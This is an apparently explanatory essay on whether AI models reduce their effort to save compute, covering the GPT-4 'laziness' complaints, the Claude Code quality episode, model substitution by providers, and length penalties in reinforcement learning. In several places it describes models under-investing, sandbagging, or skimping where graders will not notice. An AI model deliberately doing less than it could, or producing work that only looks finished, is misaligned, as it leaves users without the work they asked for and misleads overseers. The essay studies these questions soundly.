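# Whether AI models vary their effort across tasks to save compute, and how this could be tested

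## What effort means for a language model, and what is being claimed

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes its output one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The number of tokens it writes varies between requests, and so does the amount of other work it does. It may open the relevant files, run a test and check the result, or it may answer straight away. Users and researchers report that models sometimes do less than they could. One proposed explanation is that models may have picked up a tendency to save computation, which costs money, especially on tasks that look unimportant. The press picked up the idea in the last weeks of 2023, when users of OpenAI's GPT-4 complained that the model had become lazy.

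### The complaints of 2023 and the winter-break test

Matthew Wensing, a startup founder, complained that he asked GPT-4 for roughly 50 lines of code and got a few examples to use as a template, Semafor reported. Sherry's *ChatGPT Is Showing Signs of Laziness* describes a similar complaint from a Reddit user, who asked for a spreadsheet of 15 entries and received one entry, with a suggestion to fill in the rest.

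OpenAI acknowledged the problem in December. According to CIO Dive, the company had not updated the model since 11 November and had not intended any change. OpenAI added that two training runs on the same data can produce models that differ noticeably in style and refusal behavior. Two OpenAI employees blamed a known software bug for at least some of the cases. Semafor also noted that shorter answers cost less to produce and that OpenAI had just paused new subscriptions for lack of capacity, but it found no evidence of a deliberate strategy.

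The "winter break" hypothesis proposed that GPT-4 might be copying people's habit of slowing down in December. People write about this habit, models learn from what people write, and GPT-4 could read the current date in its system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes a conversation. Rob Lynch, head of product at UniCourt, tested the idea, and Willison (2023) quoted his result. Lynch wrote one system prompt with a date in May and another with a date in December, then sent the same machine-learning coding task to GPT-4 Turbo, the newest version of GPT-4, 477 times under each. The answers averaged 4,298 characters with the May date and 4,086 with the December date, though Lynch's post gave no unit and "characters" comes from BestHub's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* A t-test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large between two averages, gave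 p < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷.

The p-value is very small, but the difference is a modest 212 characters, or 5 percent. The p-value and sample size imply that individual answers had a standard deviation of around 630 characters, so a random December answer would be shorter than a random May answer only about 59 percent of the time.

Attempts to repeat the result had mixed outcomes. Sherry noted that Theia Vogel, a software developer, recreated the experiment and also got longer answers in May, while CIO Dive mentioned other users who could not reproduce it. *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023) reported an objection from Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, that answer lengths do not follow a normal distribution, so the t-test was invalid, and that a suitable test found no difference. The objection about the distribution is weaker than it sounds, because an average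 over 477 answers behaves close to normally even where single answers do not, and the p-value was small enough that a different test should still find a difference. A different or smaller set of answers would explain the disagreement better, but van der Watt gives no sample size.

The design's deeper flaw was that it compared only two strings of text. Lynch's 477 repetitions measured their effect very precisely, but could not show whether the season or some other difference between the strings caused it. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) changed only the date in the system prompts of six open models. Between two plausible dates, 38 to 81 percent of final answers differed in wording, depending on the model, and the average change in an answer's length ranged from 5 to 27 percent. Those are changes in single answers, which partly cancel in an average, so they do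 not prove that Lynch's 5 percent was an accident. But moving the date by one day, too little to change the season, still flipped a median 4.3 percent of test items between right and wrong.

Testing for a seasonal effect requires many dates. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) ran nine models under every date of 2024. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests varied with the date but followed no trend over the year (the median correlation was 0.02), and a given date moved two models in the same direction 51 percent of the time, about what chance would produce. In one model, rewording the system prompt changed accuracy as much as changing the date did. The study measured accuracy, not response length, and a search for a year-long trend would only weakly detect a slump confined to December. Still, if models had copied a seasonal habit from human calendars, they should share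 a pattern, and the study found no shared pattern.

Even if the May answers really were longer, that would not have settled much, because a shorter program can be complete and a long answer can include plenty of explanation but leave out some of the code. *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes a more direct test, built by the developer of Aider, an open-source coding assistant. In each of its 89 tasks, the model must move a piece of code from one place in a file to another. An automatic check compares the size of the moved code with the original, so a model that writes "include original method body here" in place of the code fails. GPT-4 Turbo passed 20 percent of the tasks in Aider's usual edit format. When it had to write its edits as unified diffs, a standard notation that lists removed and added lines, it passed 61 percent, and the number of tasks with placeholder comments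 fell from 12 to 4.

The model and the tasks were the same in both conditions, so the model could have written the missing code on at least some tasks. The drop from 12 to 4 is clearer evidence than the pass rate, which also counts edits that fail for clerical reasons. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which predates the complaints, passed only 26 percent in the usual format, though more than a quarter of the files were too long for it. Some of what users noticed in November may therefore not have been new.

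OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) presented the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo as a remedy for "laziness". Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* found that the new version did worse than the November one with unified diffs but better in the older edit format. So even on a direct measure of skipped work, which model ranks higher could depend on the edit format.

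### Where a model can save computation

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that send every token through the same fixed stack of layers. A model with N parameters, the numbers that training sets, needs about 2N arithmetic operations to produce one token: a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. On top of that comes attention, the step that relates the new token to the earlier ones, and its cost grows with the length of the context, meaning all the text the model has before it. For a request that takes T tokens at an average context length L, the total is roughly

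C ≈ T × (2N + aL)

where a is a constant that depends on the model's width and depth. (In models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, N counts the active ones.) A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore spends some 200 billion operations on a token before attention, whether the token is "the" or the digit on which a proof depends. Researchers have built variants that let easy tokens skip layers, but a standard transformer has no way to try harder on one token than on the next.

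Only the number of tokens, T, can vary. Raschka makes the same distinction in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*. A larger model generally uses more compute per token, while a higher effort setting lets the same model produce more tokens. Within a single request, a model can therefore save compute only by writing less, making fewer tool calls (requests to an outside program, for example to open a file or run a test), or stopping sooner. Skipping a tool call saves the compute needed both to write the request and to process the result.

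A provider can also save compute by switching users to a smaller model or lowering a limit on output. To users, the result may look just like a model that has reduced its effort, but these savings are the provider's choice and are not evidence of how the model itself distributes its work.

### Reasoning tokens, adaptive thinking and effort settings

Counting the characters in the answer, as Lynch's test did, would miss most of the work a model does today. Current models write reasoning tokens, text in which they work on the problem, before they answer. OpenAI hides this text from developers but bills it as output and reports its length, which can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. In a sample usage record from Anthropic's developer guide *Steering thinking*, 312 of the 348 output tokens were reasoning, so the visible answer was about a tenth of the total.

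The model partly controls how much it reasons. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses the name adaptive thinking for a mode in which the model's own output, rather than an outside rule, determines whether it reasons before answering each request and for how long. The model either starts to write reasoning or goes straight to the answer, and its reasoning ends when it produces a closing marker. It may write no reasoning for a simple factual question. Developers cannot turn this mode off on Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. OpenAI describes similar behaviour in its own models, which use fewer tokens on simpler tasks at any setting.

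The user or the provider sets the rest through an effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons and acts. Anthropic offers five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. OpenAI's levels run from none to max, and each model accepts only some of them. Google calls its equivalent for Gemini models the thinking level, and Google Cloud lists defaults that range from minimal to high, depending on the model.

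These controls change how a model tends to behave, and developers train the model to respond to them. Anthropic's *Effort*, the documentation for its setting, calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* also treats the levels as relative guidelines. At a low setting, Claude still reasons about a hard problem, but less than it would at a high one. A separate hard limit, by contrast, can cut a model off in mid-sentence.

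Two details in Anthropic's documentation are relevant to the complaints of 2023. On Claude Fable 5.2, the effort setting barely changes the length of replies, so a model could do far less work and still return an answer of the usual length. In long agent prompts, Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model, is more likely at low effort to skip a search, skip a check or stop early. These behaviors are much like what users call laziness, and here they result from a documented setting. Many people never change this setting from its default. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium, while earlier Opus models defaulted to high, so the same request with no setting specified now runs one level lower. Anthropic also changed a default in its coding tool, Claude Code, in 2026.

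Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) connected the new model's effort control to business customers' worries about their AI bills. When Anthropic extended the control to everyone who uses Claude's website, it told them that lower settings answer faster and use up their allowance more slowly. Nobody disputes that people choose lower settings to save computation. The open question is what happens to the model's effort when the setting stays fixed. The wording of the request has to stay fixed too, since a line such as "Please think hard before responding" also makes Claude more likely to reason. Any remaining variation comes from the model's response to the task itself.

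### Effort, ability, difficulty and importance

A programming example shows how the terms differ. A company's program prints dates in the form 03/04/2026, which British and American customers read differently. A user asks a coding agent, a model that can open files and run programs, to change every date to the form 2026-04-03. Thirteen of the fourteen files that print dates call the same formatting function. The fourteenth builds its date from separate pieces, so a search for the function will miss it.

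*Effort* is how much work the model does when it could have done more or less: reasoning tokens, tool calls, files read and checks made. In one run, the agent searches once, edits thirteen files and reports that it has finished. In another, it opens every file that handles a date, finds a fourteenth that needs editing, runs the program and checks its output. Tokens are only a rough gauge of effort, because an agent can use thousands of them going over the same thirteen files.

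*Ability* is what the model can do when it works as hard as is useful. A tester can't observe ability directly but can measure a ceiling, which is the success rate the model reaches when pushed to full effort. The measured ceiling is a lower bound on ability, because a better instruction might have raised it. Suppose the agent converts all fourteen files in 95 of 100 runs at full effort and in 70 of 100 under ordinary conditions. The ceiling is 95 percent, and the shortfall, the gap between the two rates, is 25 percentage points. A model's behaviour can change while its ability stays the same. AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* drew this distinction about an earlier round of complaints, and added that it is little comfort to someone whose old prompts have stopped working.

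*Difficulty* is how much work a given model needs to solve a task reliably. The fourteenth file makes this task harder than it looks. How hard it is depends on the model, because one that immediately suspects the function misses some dates will need fewer steps.

*Importance* is how much depends on the task being done well, judging only from what the model is shown. Missing a date in a program that prints canteen menus puzzles an employee, while missing one in a program that prints expiry dates on medicine means a patient may take a drug months too late, even though the edit is the same. But if neither the request nor the files mention medicine, the model has no information that distinguishes the two tasks, so they count as equally important here.

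In real work, more important tasks also tend to be more difficult. Medical software, for example, is often older and more convoluted than a program that prints menus. If an agent reads more files when working on medical software, it may be doing so because the code is harder to follow rather than because mistakes could harm patients.

### Four claims in one hypothesis

The hypothesis that models ration their effort combines four claims: that effort varies between tasks, that it varies with the task's importance, that it varies because the model treats computation as something to conserve, and that the result is worse than the user would want. People often argue for one of these claims and wrongly assume that the others follow.

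Effort can vary with a task's difficulty, regardless of its importance. A model may write 200 reasoning tokens on a sum and 20,000 on a proof, and these counts may stay the same even if the sum is part of a bridge design and the proof is homework. Providers advertise this kind of variation.

Effort can also vary with a task's importance for reasons unrelated to saving compute. Training text contains a great deal of careful medical software with many tests, and far fewer tests for menu printers. A model that imitates both will check the medicine labels more thoroughly, and would do so even if compute were unlimited. The winter-break hypothesis was of this type. Matei Zaharia, chief technology officer of the data company Databricks, suggested to CIO Dive that December text in the training data might be less detailed, and also that the small gap could be chance. If Lynch's result had held up,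 it would have shown a habit copied from training text, without showing that the model was saving compute.

Economising means reducing effort because the model treats computation as something to conserve, whether through calculation or a habit left by training. Neither requires a wish to save. Economising can also be harmless. If training deducts a little reward for every token, a model may drop its third re-check of an answer that was already right, and the user gets the same answer sooner. Nor does economising have to depend on a task's importance, since a model could reduce its effort on every task by a fifth.

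The harmful case is under-investment, in which a model puts in less effort than the user would want and more effort would have improved the result. In the example, the agent under-invests if it stops at thirteen files when one more search would have found the fourteenth. Under-investment does not imply that the model is reducing effort to save compute. It can have other causes, such as the software bug that may have left users with half-finished work in 2023.

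Each claim needs its own evidence. Token counts are enough to show that effort varies. To show that effort depends on a task's importance, a tester has to change the stakes and keep the difficulty constant. To show that it depends on the penalty for using compute, the tester has to change that penalty or compare models trained with different ones. To show that lower effort hurt a user, the tester has to rerun the task with more effort and get a better result. Lynch's test addressed the first claim at most.

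There are three competing explanations for reports that models skimp on work. The first is that a model did less because someone turned down a product setting, or because it could not have done better. The second is that training rewards correct answers that use fewer tokens, so models learn to use less effort by habit. The third is that models skimp where nobody will notice, because training rewards work that looks finished to the grader.

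## The view that product settings or limited ability explain the differences

In the best-documented case of a model seeming to grow lazy, the cause was changes its maker had made to the product around it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is an application that sends requests to a Claude model and carries out the model's tool calls. In the spring of 2026, its users complained for about six weeks that it had become careless and forgetful. In a postmortem of 23 April, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three separate changes.

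### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February with the default effort set to high, and some users found that it occasionally reasoned for so long that the interface looked frozen. On 4 March the company lowered the default to medium for both Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6. In its internal tests, medium effort had led to slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices showing where to change the setting, but most people left it at medium, and on 7 April the company raised the default.

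Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation history, so it can later see why it made an edit. On 26 March Anthropic introduced a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour, but a bug cleared it on every turn after that. Claude was left with only its most recent block of reasoning, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. The bug also stopped Claude Code from reusing stored input, which Anthropic believes is why some users' allowances ran out early. So a fault that looked like an attempt to save compute probably made each request use more of it. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

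Six days later Anthropic released Opus 4.7, a wordier model, and added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no drop in performance. During the investigation the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It removed the length limits on 20 April.

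That 3 percent is the only loss Anthropic quantified, and it came from a change that lasted four days. An outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD, gives a sense of what users had noticed in March. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had moved from reading first to editing first, with shallower reasoning. Bruno's popular account, *Zdá se vám, že "zhloupl" váš chatbot?* (2026), says that Claude went from reading nearly seven related files before each fix to two at most, and made a third of its edits blind. Those figures come second-hand from a social media post.

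A model that rationed its own effort would read fewer files, but so would a model running at a lower effort setting, and the session files alone are not enough to distinguish the two. The stronger evidence for the product explanation is that, according to Anthropic, the changes did not affect the API, which developers use to call the same models directly from their own programs. If the model itself had a habit of limiting effort, it should have shown up there too. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were real but the models were not the cause.

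This explanation relies on Anthropic's own account. InfoQ quoted commenters who suspected that Anthropic had wanted to cut costs and used waiting times as an excuse. But even if they were right, Anthropic was saving compute, not the model.

### Routers, fallbacks and substitutes

A provider can also answer a request with a different model. OpenAI did so openly when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, using a router that sent each ChatGPT message to one of several variants, some quick and some built to reason at length (Fortune, 2025). The router broke for part of a day just after the launch, and Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) quoted chief executive Sam Altman as saying that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* warns developers that requests resembling security work may go to GPT-5.2 instead of the model they asked for.

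Anthropic went further for a short time with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It sent requests about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model and notified the user. Fable 5 still answered requests about building frontier AI systems, but Anthropic had applied measures to make those answers less useful, without notifying the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the company expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, and that it apologised and made the restriction visible soon after researchers protested. To the user, a covertly weakened answer would have looked just like sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. A restriction on so few requests, all on one subject, can't account for widespread complaints, but the policy did make testing harder. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*,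 even professional evaluators could not readily tell which model had answered them, and on one benchmark the rate of fallback to a weaker model reached 100 percent.

The problem is much larger outside the official channels. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined unofficial resellers that offer cheap access to well-known models, and found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints (addresses to which programs send requests) from three of the services. Eleven failed a check that compares a model's answers with the known response patterns of other models. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 percent through Google and about 37 percent through the resellers. Someone who bought access this way could easily attribute the lower score to reduced effort by Gemini.

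Some products may substitute one model for another. Reddit users reported that Claude Code handed subtasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected, which they could see only in detailed logs. InfoQ repeated the reports without confirming them.

### How an outsider can test for a changed model

Asking a model what it is does not settle the matter. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) could usually make a model claim another identity by adding one line to its system prompt. When they asked models about their own size or compression, the models answered correctly less than 5 percent of the time.

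Comparing samples works better. In the method of Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, a tester sends the same 25 or so prompts to endpoints A and B about ten times each, with the usual randomness on, so that each endpoint returns a spread of answers. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same character, and then computes

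D = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 × S(A, B)

where S(A, A) is the average match between two answers from A, S(B, B) the same for B, and S(A, B) the average match between an answer from A and one from B. If two answers from the same endpoint agree at 200 positions on average and answers from different endpoints at only 170, D is 200 + 200 − 340 = 60. If both endpoints serve the same model, D should be close to zero. To see how far from zero chance can push it, the tester shuffles all the answers into two random piles, recomputes D, and repeats this many times. A real D larger than nearly all the shuffled ones means that the endpoints differ.

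In simulations, the test by Gao and colleagues had a median 77.4 percent chance of detecting a compressed or watermarked model. In the summer of 2024 they tried it on 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

Honest providers choose different levels of randomness, repetition penalties and default system prompts, so a difference doesn't prove cheating. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, widened the range of acceptable behaviour to cover such choices. With that allowance and 200 requests, adapted versions of two earlier tests, including Gao's, never caught a provider that used a cheaper model for one request in ten. TokenRhythm's own test runs the advertised model locally, scores how unlikely that model would be to give each answer, adjusts for the randomness of the whole batch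 and counts the answers that still look unusually unlikely. It caught the same substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings, but never in one of the others. The tester also needs a copy of the advertised model, and nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI has one for Claude or GPT.

Outsiders can still check whether a closed model's endpoint has changed over time. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, set the randomness to zero, where a model should always pick its most probable next token, and looked for prompts at which two tokens are so nearly tied that the answer still varies. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the two answers disappears. Each daily check needs only five such prompts, sampled three times each. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 monitored endpoints showed a lasting change. In one case, the provider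 confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests to an entirely different model.

Such a test shows that something changed, but not what changed or whether it made the answers worse. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes between a provider that swaps one model for another and a configuration that drifts behind an unchanged name. Even the provider can miss this drift. Chauvin and colleagues describe how infrastructure bugs in 2025 degraded Claude's answers for weeks before Anthropic found them, affecting 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak.

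Running any of these tests on the API would not have helped users of Claude Code. The results would have correctly shown that Claude had not changed, because the problem was in the application, which was sending Claude a lower effort value and a damaged history.

### Rising expectations

Some complaints that models have got worse may arise even when the provider has changed nothing. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and can prefer one, call a tie or reject both as bad. It uses the 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were fixed versions, such as dated releases. For the same pair of models, the share of votes that rejected both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1 percent. The share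 rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough early and late votes to compare directly, and overall it rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent in those pairs.

In 2024, when voters picked a winner, they picked the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start. If one model in a pair had gotten worse, that share should have changed. The study, which identified voters by network address, also found that individual voters became harsher, by 1.90 points a month among those active for at least a month. Newcomers were harsher from their first vote.

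Harder questions are the obvious alternative explanation for the trend. Controls for language, subject, difficulty and length lowered it only to 1.57 points a month, and it was still 1.30 on easy one-turn questions in English. But the records omit the text of the prompts, so Chen and colleagues could not compare votes on identical questions, and the controls might have missed a gradual shift towards requests that older models handle badly. They also could not tell from the votes whether people had raised their standards or learned to spot more mistakes, both of which would be changes in the people judging.

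The study is also relevant to the 2023 complaints about GPT-4, because the November release of GPT-4 Turbo wrote answers of nearly constant length while it was on the site.

Rising expectations, at a drift of 1.7 points a month, would give an unchanged product many new critics within a year. But that drift is too slow to explain a wave of complaints that starts within days of an update, and it cannot change how many files an agent opens. The study's votes also end in August 2024, before long reasoning and coding agents were common. Of 18 fixed models with enough votes, 17 appeared to get significantly worse, but the average trend fell from 1.40 points to 0.19 after the researchers subtracted the monthly shift they had measured on other models. Future complaints could be checked in a similar way, by having people judge an unchanged model over the same months.

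### Small errors over many steps

A model can also fail a long task while working as hard as it can. Suppose that a task takes n steps, that each step succeeds with probability p whatever happened before, and that a single uncorrected error spoils the result. The chance that the whole task succeeds is then

P = pⁿ

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 258 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 13% | 0.5% |
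| 99% | 90% | 37% | 7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 77% |

At 99 percent reliability per step, half of all runs contain an error by step 69. An agent that converts the dates in fourteen files with 99 percent reliability per file will get at least one file wrong in about 13 runs out of 100. To a user, the agent seems to try harder on short jobs than on long ones, even though its effort is the same at every step. The formula can also account for some cases of early stopping, if there is a small chance at each step that the agent wrongly judges the work complete.

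Small changes in a product also have larger effects on long tasks. If a new setting lowers reliability per step from 99.5 to 99 percent, the success rate on a five-step test falls from 97.5 to 95.1 percent, which an internal evaluation could easily miss. On a 100-step job, it falls from 61 to 37 percent. This may partly explain why Anthropic's tests showed only a slight loss at medium effort while people who used Claude Code all day noticed a larger one, but that is a guess, because the postmortem gives no results by task length.

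The formula's assumptions are too pessimistic for a good agent, which can go back and correct its errors. If it checks its work and repairs nine errors in ten, the failure rate per step drops from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and the 258-step task succeeds 77 percent of the time instead of 7 percent. But checking takes effort, so a model that fails 93 long tasks out of 100 may be at the limit of its ability, or it may have been able to check its work and not done so. The failure rate is consistent with both explanations, and a dispute over models that failed long versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle was partly about the same ambiguity.

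### Where the model's choice comes back in

The product explanation accounts well for changes over time, because the date of a settings change can match the date of a wave of complaints. It explains much less about why a model works hard on one request and barely at all on the next, on the same day and at the same setting. With adaptive thinking, the model itself sets how much it reasons on each request. For example, the Claude Code episode started with a complaint that Opus 4.6 occasionally reasoned for far too long at high effort, and nobody at Anthropic had picked the requests on which this happened.

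The same holds for the cut in March. Anthropic lowered the overall effort level, but the model's behaviour determined where the reductions fell. The postmortem is compatible with reductions that fell evenly on all tasks, mostly on easy ones, or mostly on tasks that looked unimportant. Bruno adds that Anthropic had introduced adaptive thinking in February, and that Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, confirmed that on some requests the model had not reasoned at all. If that is accurate, this product change gave the model more control over how much work it did.

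The limit on words between tool calls applied only to what Claude wrote, not to how carefully it worked, yet its score on one evaluation fell. Claude may have needed those words to work out its next step, in which case the limit made it less able to do the task. Or it may have responded to a request for brevity by doing less work. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ believed the second explanation, and blamed Claude's failure to reread its sources on both the instruction to be concise and training that rewarded plausible, confident answers. If so, the instruction only triggered a habit the model had learned in training.

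## The view that training teaches models to economise

Developers have a motive to train reasoning models to write less, because every token costs money to produce. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, gives serving cost as a reason for its length penalty. On the economising view, such training leaves models with a habit of doing less, even on requests where more work would help. The published training recipes show how this habit could form, and they differ in ways that should produce different habits.

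### How a reward puts a price on tokens

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same problem several times and a checker scores each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to write text like the attempts that scored above the group's average, and less likely to write like the rest. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, an attempt's length doesn't directly affect its score.

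Now suppose the developers deduct 1/10,000 of a point for each token. Three attempts reach the right answer, in 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, and a fourth gets it wrong in 2,000. They score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and −0.2, an average of 0.475. Without the deduction, all three right answers would have scored 0.25 above the average, and training would have reinforced them equally. With it, the shortest scores 0.425 above the average and the longest only 0.025, so training pushes the model towards the short solution.

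This pressure grows as the model improves. Once every attempt at a problem is correct, the attempts' scores differ only because of length. The same is true when every attempt fails. The shortest failure then scores best, and over many hard problems that would train a model to give up early.

Some recipes avoid this by penalising only correct answers. One by Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette, as *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) sets it out, gives a wrong answer nothing and a correct one

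R = 1 − α × σ((length − mean) / standard deviation)

where the mean and standard deviation describe the correct answers to the same problem, σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 0.2, a correct answer of average length earns 0.9. A proof that needs 20,000 tokens loses nothing for being longer than a sum, because the formula compares it only with other proofs of the same statement.

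Penalties like these can harm a model's reasoning. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) found that a model trained with Arora and Zanette's penalty shortened its reasoning on easy problems so much that it left out critical steps, yet still wrote too much on hard ones. In the experiments of *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026), an explicit length penalty worked against the reward for accuracy until the model collapsed into truncated, incorrect answers. Both papers promote alternatives to such penalties, so the researchers had reason to look for failures, but the economising view does predict the failures they found.

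A limit on length can have a similar effect without a per-token penalty. Each attempt in training has to stop somewhere, and an answer that is unfinished by then usually counts as wrong. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) objects that this punishes a long but correct line of thought as severely as a mistake. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) scores an overlong answer at −1, below a wrong one. Under that rule, a model close to the limit does better to give any answer than to keep working. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) starts its deduction in a buffer zone before the limit and always applies the full penalty to an attempt that the limit cuts off.

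Pressure towards short answers can arise by accident. DeepSeek generates training attempts continuously and updates the model once enough have finished. Short attempts finish first, so they dominated the early batches. DeepSeek discarded some short attempts to stop the model from overfitting to very short answers.

### DeepSeek's training on stated effort levels

Effort settings come out of the same machinery. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek put a line in the system prompt that gives a reasoning effort b between 1 and 100, and made the length penalty depend on b:

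penalty = k(b) × reasoning tokens / reference length, up to a cap

k(b) = k₀ × exp(−(b − b_min) / τ)

Here k₀ is the penalty rate at the lowest effort level, b_min, and τ controls how quickly the rate falls as b rises. Training compares each attempt only with others on the same problem at the same effort level, so a long answer at effort 90 is never compared with a short one at effort 30. The model learns to write less when the prompt contains a low effort number because long answers lost more reward at low effort levels. Customers choose among three presets, which DeepSeek maps to 50, 75 and 100.

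Across eight tests of mathematics, science, knowledge and code, raising b from 25 to 100 made answers between 2.0 and 3.1 times longer, but the gain in accuracy varied widely. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 1.3 points. On MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems, the average answer grew from 29,100 to 86,100 tokens and accuracy rose from 25.3 to 65.6 percent. So at the low setting the model fell 40 points short of what it could do on the hardest problems, and only slightly short on the science questions. Training produced this shortfall, although the low effort was requested through a number in the prompt.

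The link is weaker for coding agents. Higher effort always produced more output, but the success rate often levelled off or dipped at intermediate settings. The penalty also counts only reasoning tokens, so it gives an agent no direct incentive to open fewer files or run fewer tests. If such an agent skips a test, it may be because it cut the reasoning that would have led it to run the test.

Other laboratories use variations on this method. According to Raschka, Thinking Machines Lab trained its open model Inkling with a stated effort level and a matching penalty per token, but did not publish the formula. DeepSeek trained its earlier V4 with a separate length penalty and context window for each reasoning mode. NVIDIA adjusted rewards for length on only about 2.5 percent of the reinforcement-learning prompts for its Nemotron 3 Ultra. OpenAI has not disclosed how it trains its effort settings,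 so the economising view of GPT models rests on analogy with open models.

### A relative limit: adaptive effort control

*e1* (Kleinman, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Amazon's cloud division, considers the natural way to express the trade-off, reward minus a fixed penalty for each token. It accepts this as the right measure of a finished model but argues that it is a poor training objective. If a hard problem needs so many tokens that the total penalty exceeds the reward for solving it, the best policy is not to attempt it. On an easy problem, the penalty is small for almost any answer, so the model learns little about being brief.

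Their method, adaptive effort control, replaces the fixed penalty on length with a length limit that depends on the problem. In each round of training, the researchers take a maths problem and pick an effort level r at random between 0.2 and 1. They add a sentence giving r as a percentage, such as "Let's spend 20% effort", and have the model attempt the problem 16 times. To set the length limit, they multiply the average length of the correct attempts by 2.5 and by r. An attempt earns 1 if it is correct and shorter than the limit, and 0 otherwise.

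Suppose the correct attempts average 4,000 tokens. At 100 percent effort the limit is 10,000 tokens, which only a rambling answer would reach. At 40 percent it is 4,000, the same as the average. At 20 percent it is 2,000, so a correct answer of 2,500 tokens gets no more reward than a wrong one. As the model learns to answer more briefly, the average falls, and so does the limit. If no attempt is correct, there is no limit, so the model isn't penalised for writing at length on a problem it hasn't yet solved.

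The team trained models of four sizes, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on about 40,000 maths problems. The stated effort percentage made no difference to the output until the models learned what it meant. By the end, reasoning was about a third as long as in the starting models, with equal or better accuracy on maths, so much of the removed reasoning had evidently been unnecessary. On one easy problem about bags of gold coins, a model wrote 1,183 tokens at 100 percent effort and 224 at 50 percent, and got it right both times.

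The model also wrote less in subjects outside its maths training, and there its accuracy sometimes fell. On the LSAT, the American law school admission test, it wrote less and scored better. On GPQA and on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, it wrote much less and scored worse than both the starting model and a model given the same kind of maths training without the effort objective. Maths training alone therefore does not explain the loss. Since accuracy on these exams also rose with the stated effort, more tokens would have helped. A known change in training thus caused the model to both economise and under-invest, which is the most direct evidence for this view in the published training recipes. However, the models are small by current standards, and the researchers had set out to shorten their answers.

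### How much effort would be worth it

We can only say that a model does too little if we have an idea of how much would be right. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked on this problem in 1991, calling it metareasoning, or reasoning about how much to reason. They treated each computation as an action like any other, worth taking if the expected improvement in the resulting decision outweighs the time it takes.

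A simple version for a language model has four quantities. Let v be the importance of the task, t the number of tokens spent on it, λ the cost of a token, and p(t) the chance of success after t tokens. The best t maximises

v × p(t) − λt

Suppose that success becomes more likely with diminishing returns, p(t) = 1 − exp(−t/d), where d stands for difficulty. After d tokens the chance of success is 63 percent, and after 3d tokens it is 95 percent. One more token is worth buying as long as it adds more to the expected value than it costs, so the best stopping point is where (v/d) × exp(−t/d) has fallen to λ. Solving for t gives

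t* = d × ln(v / (λd))

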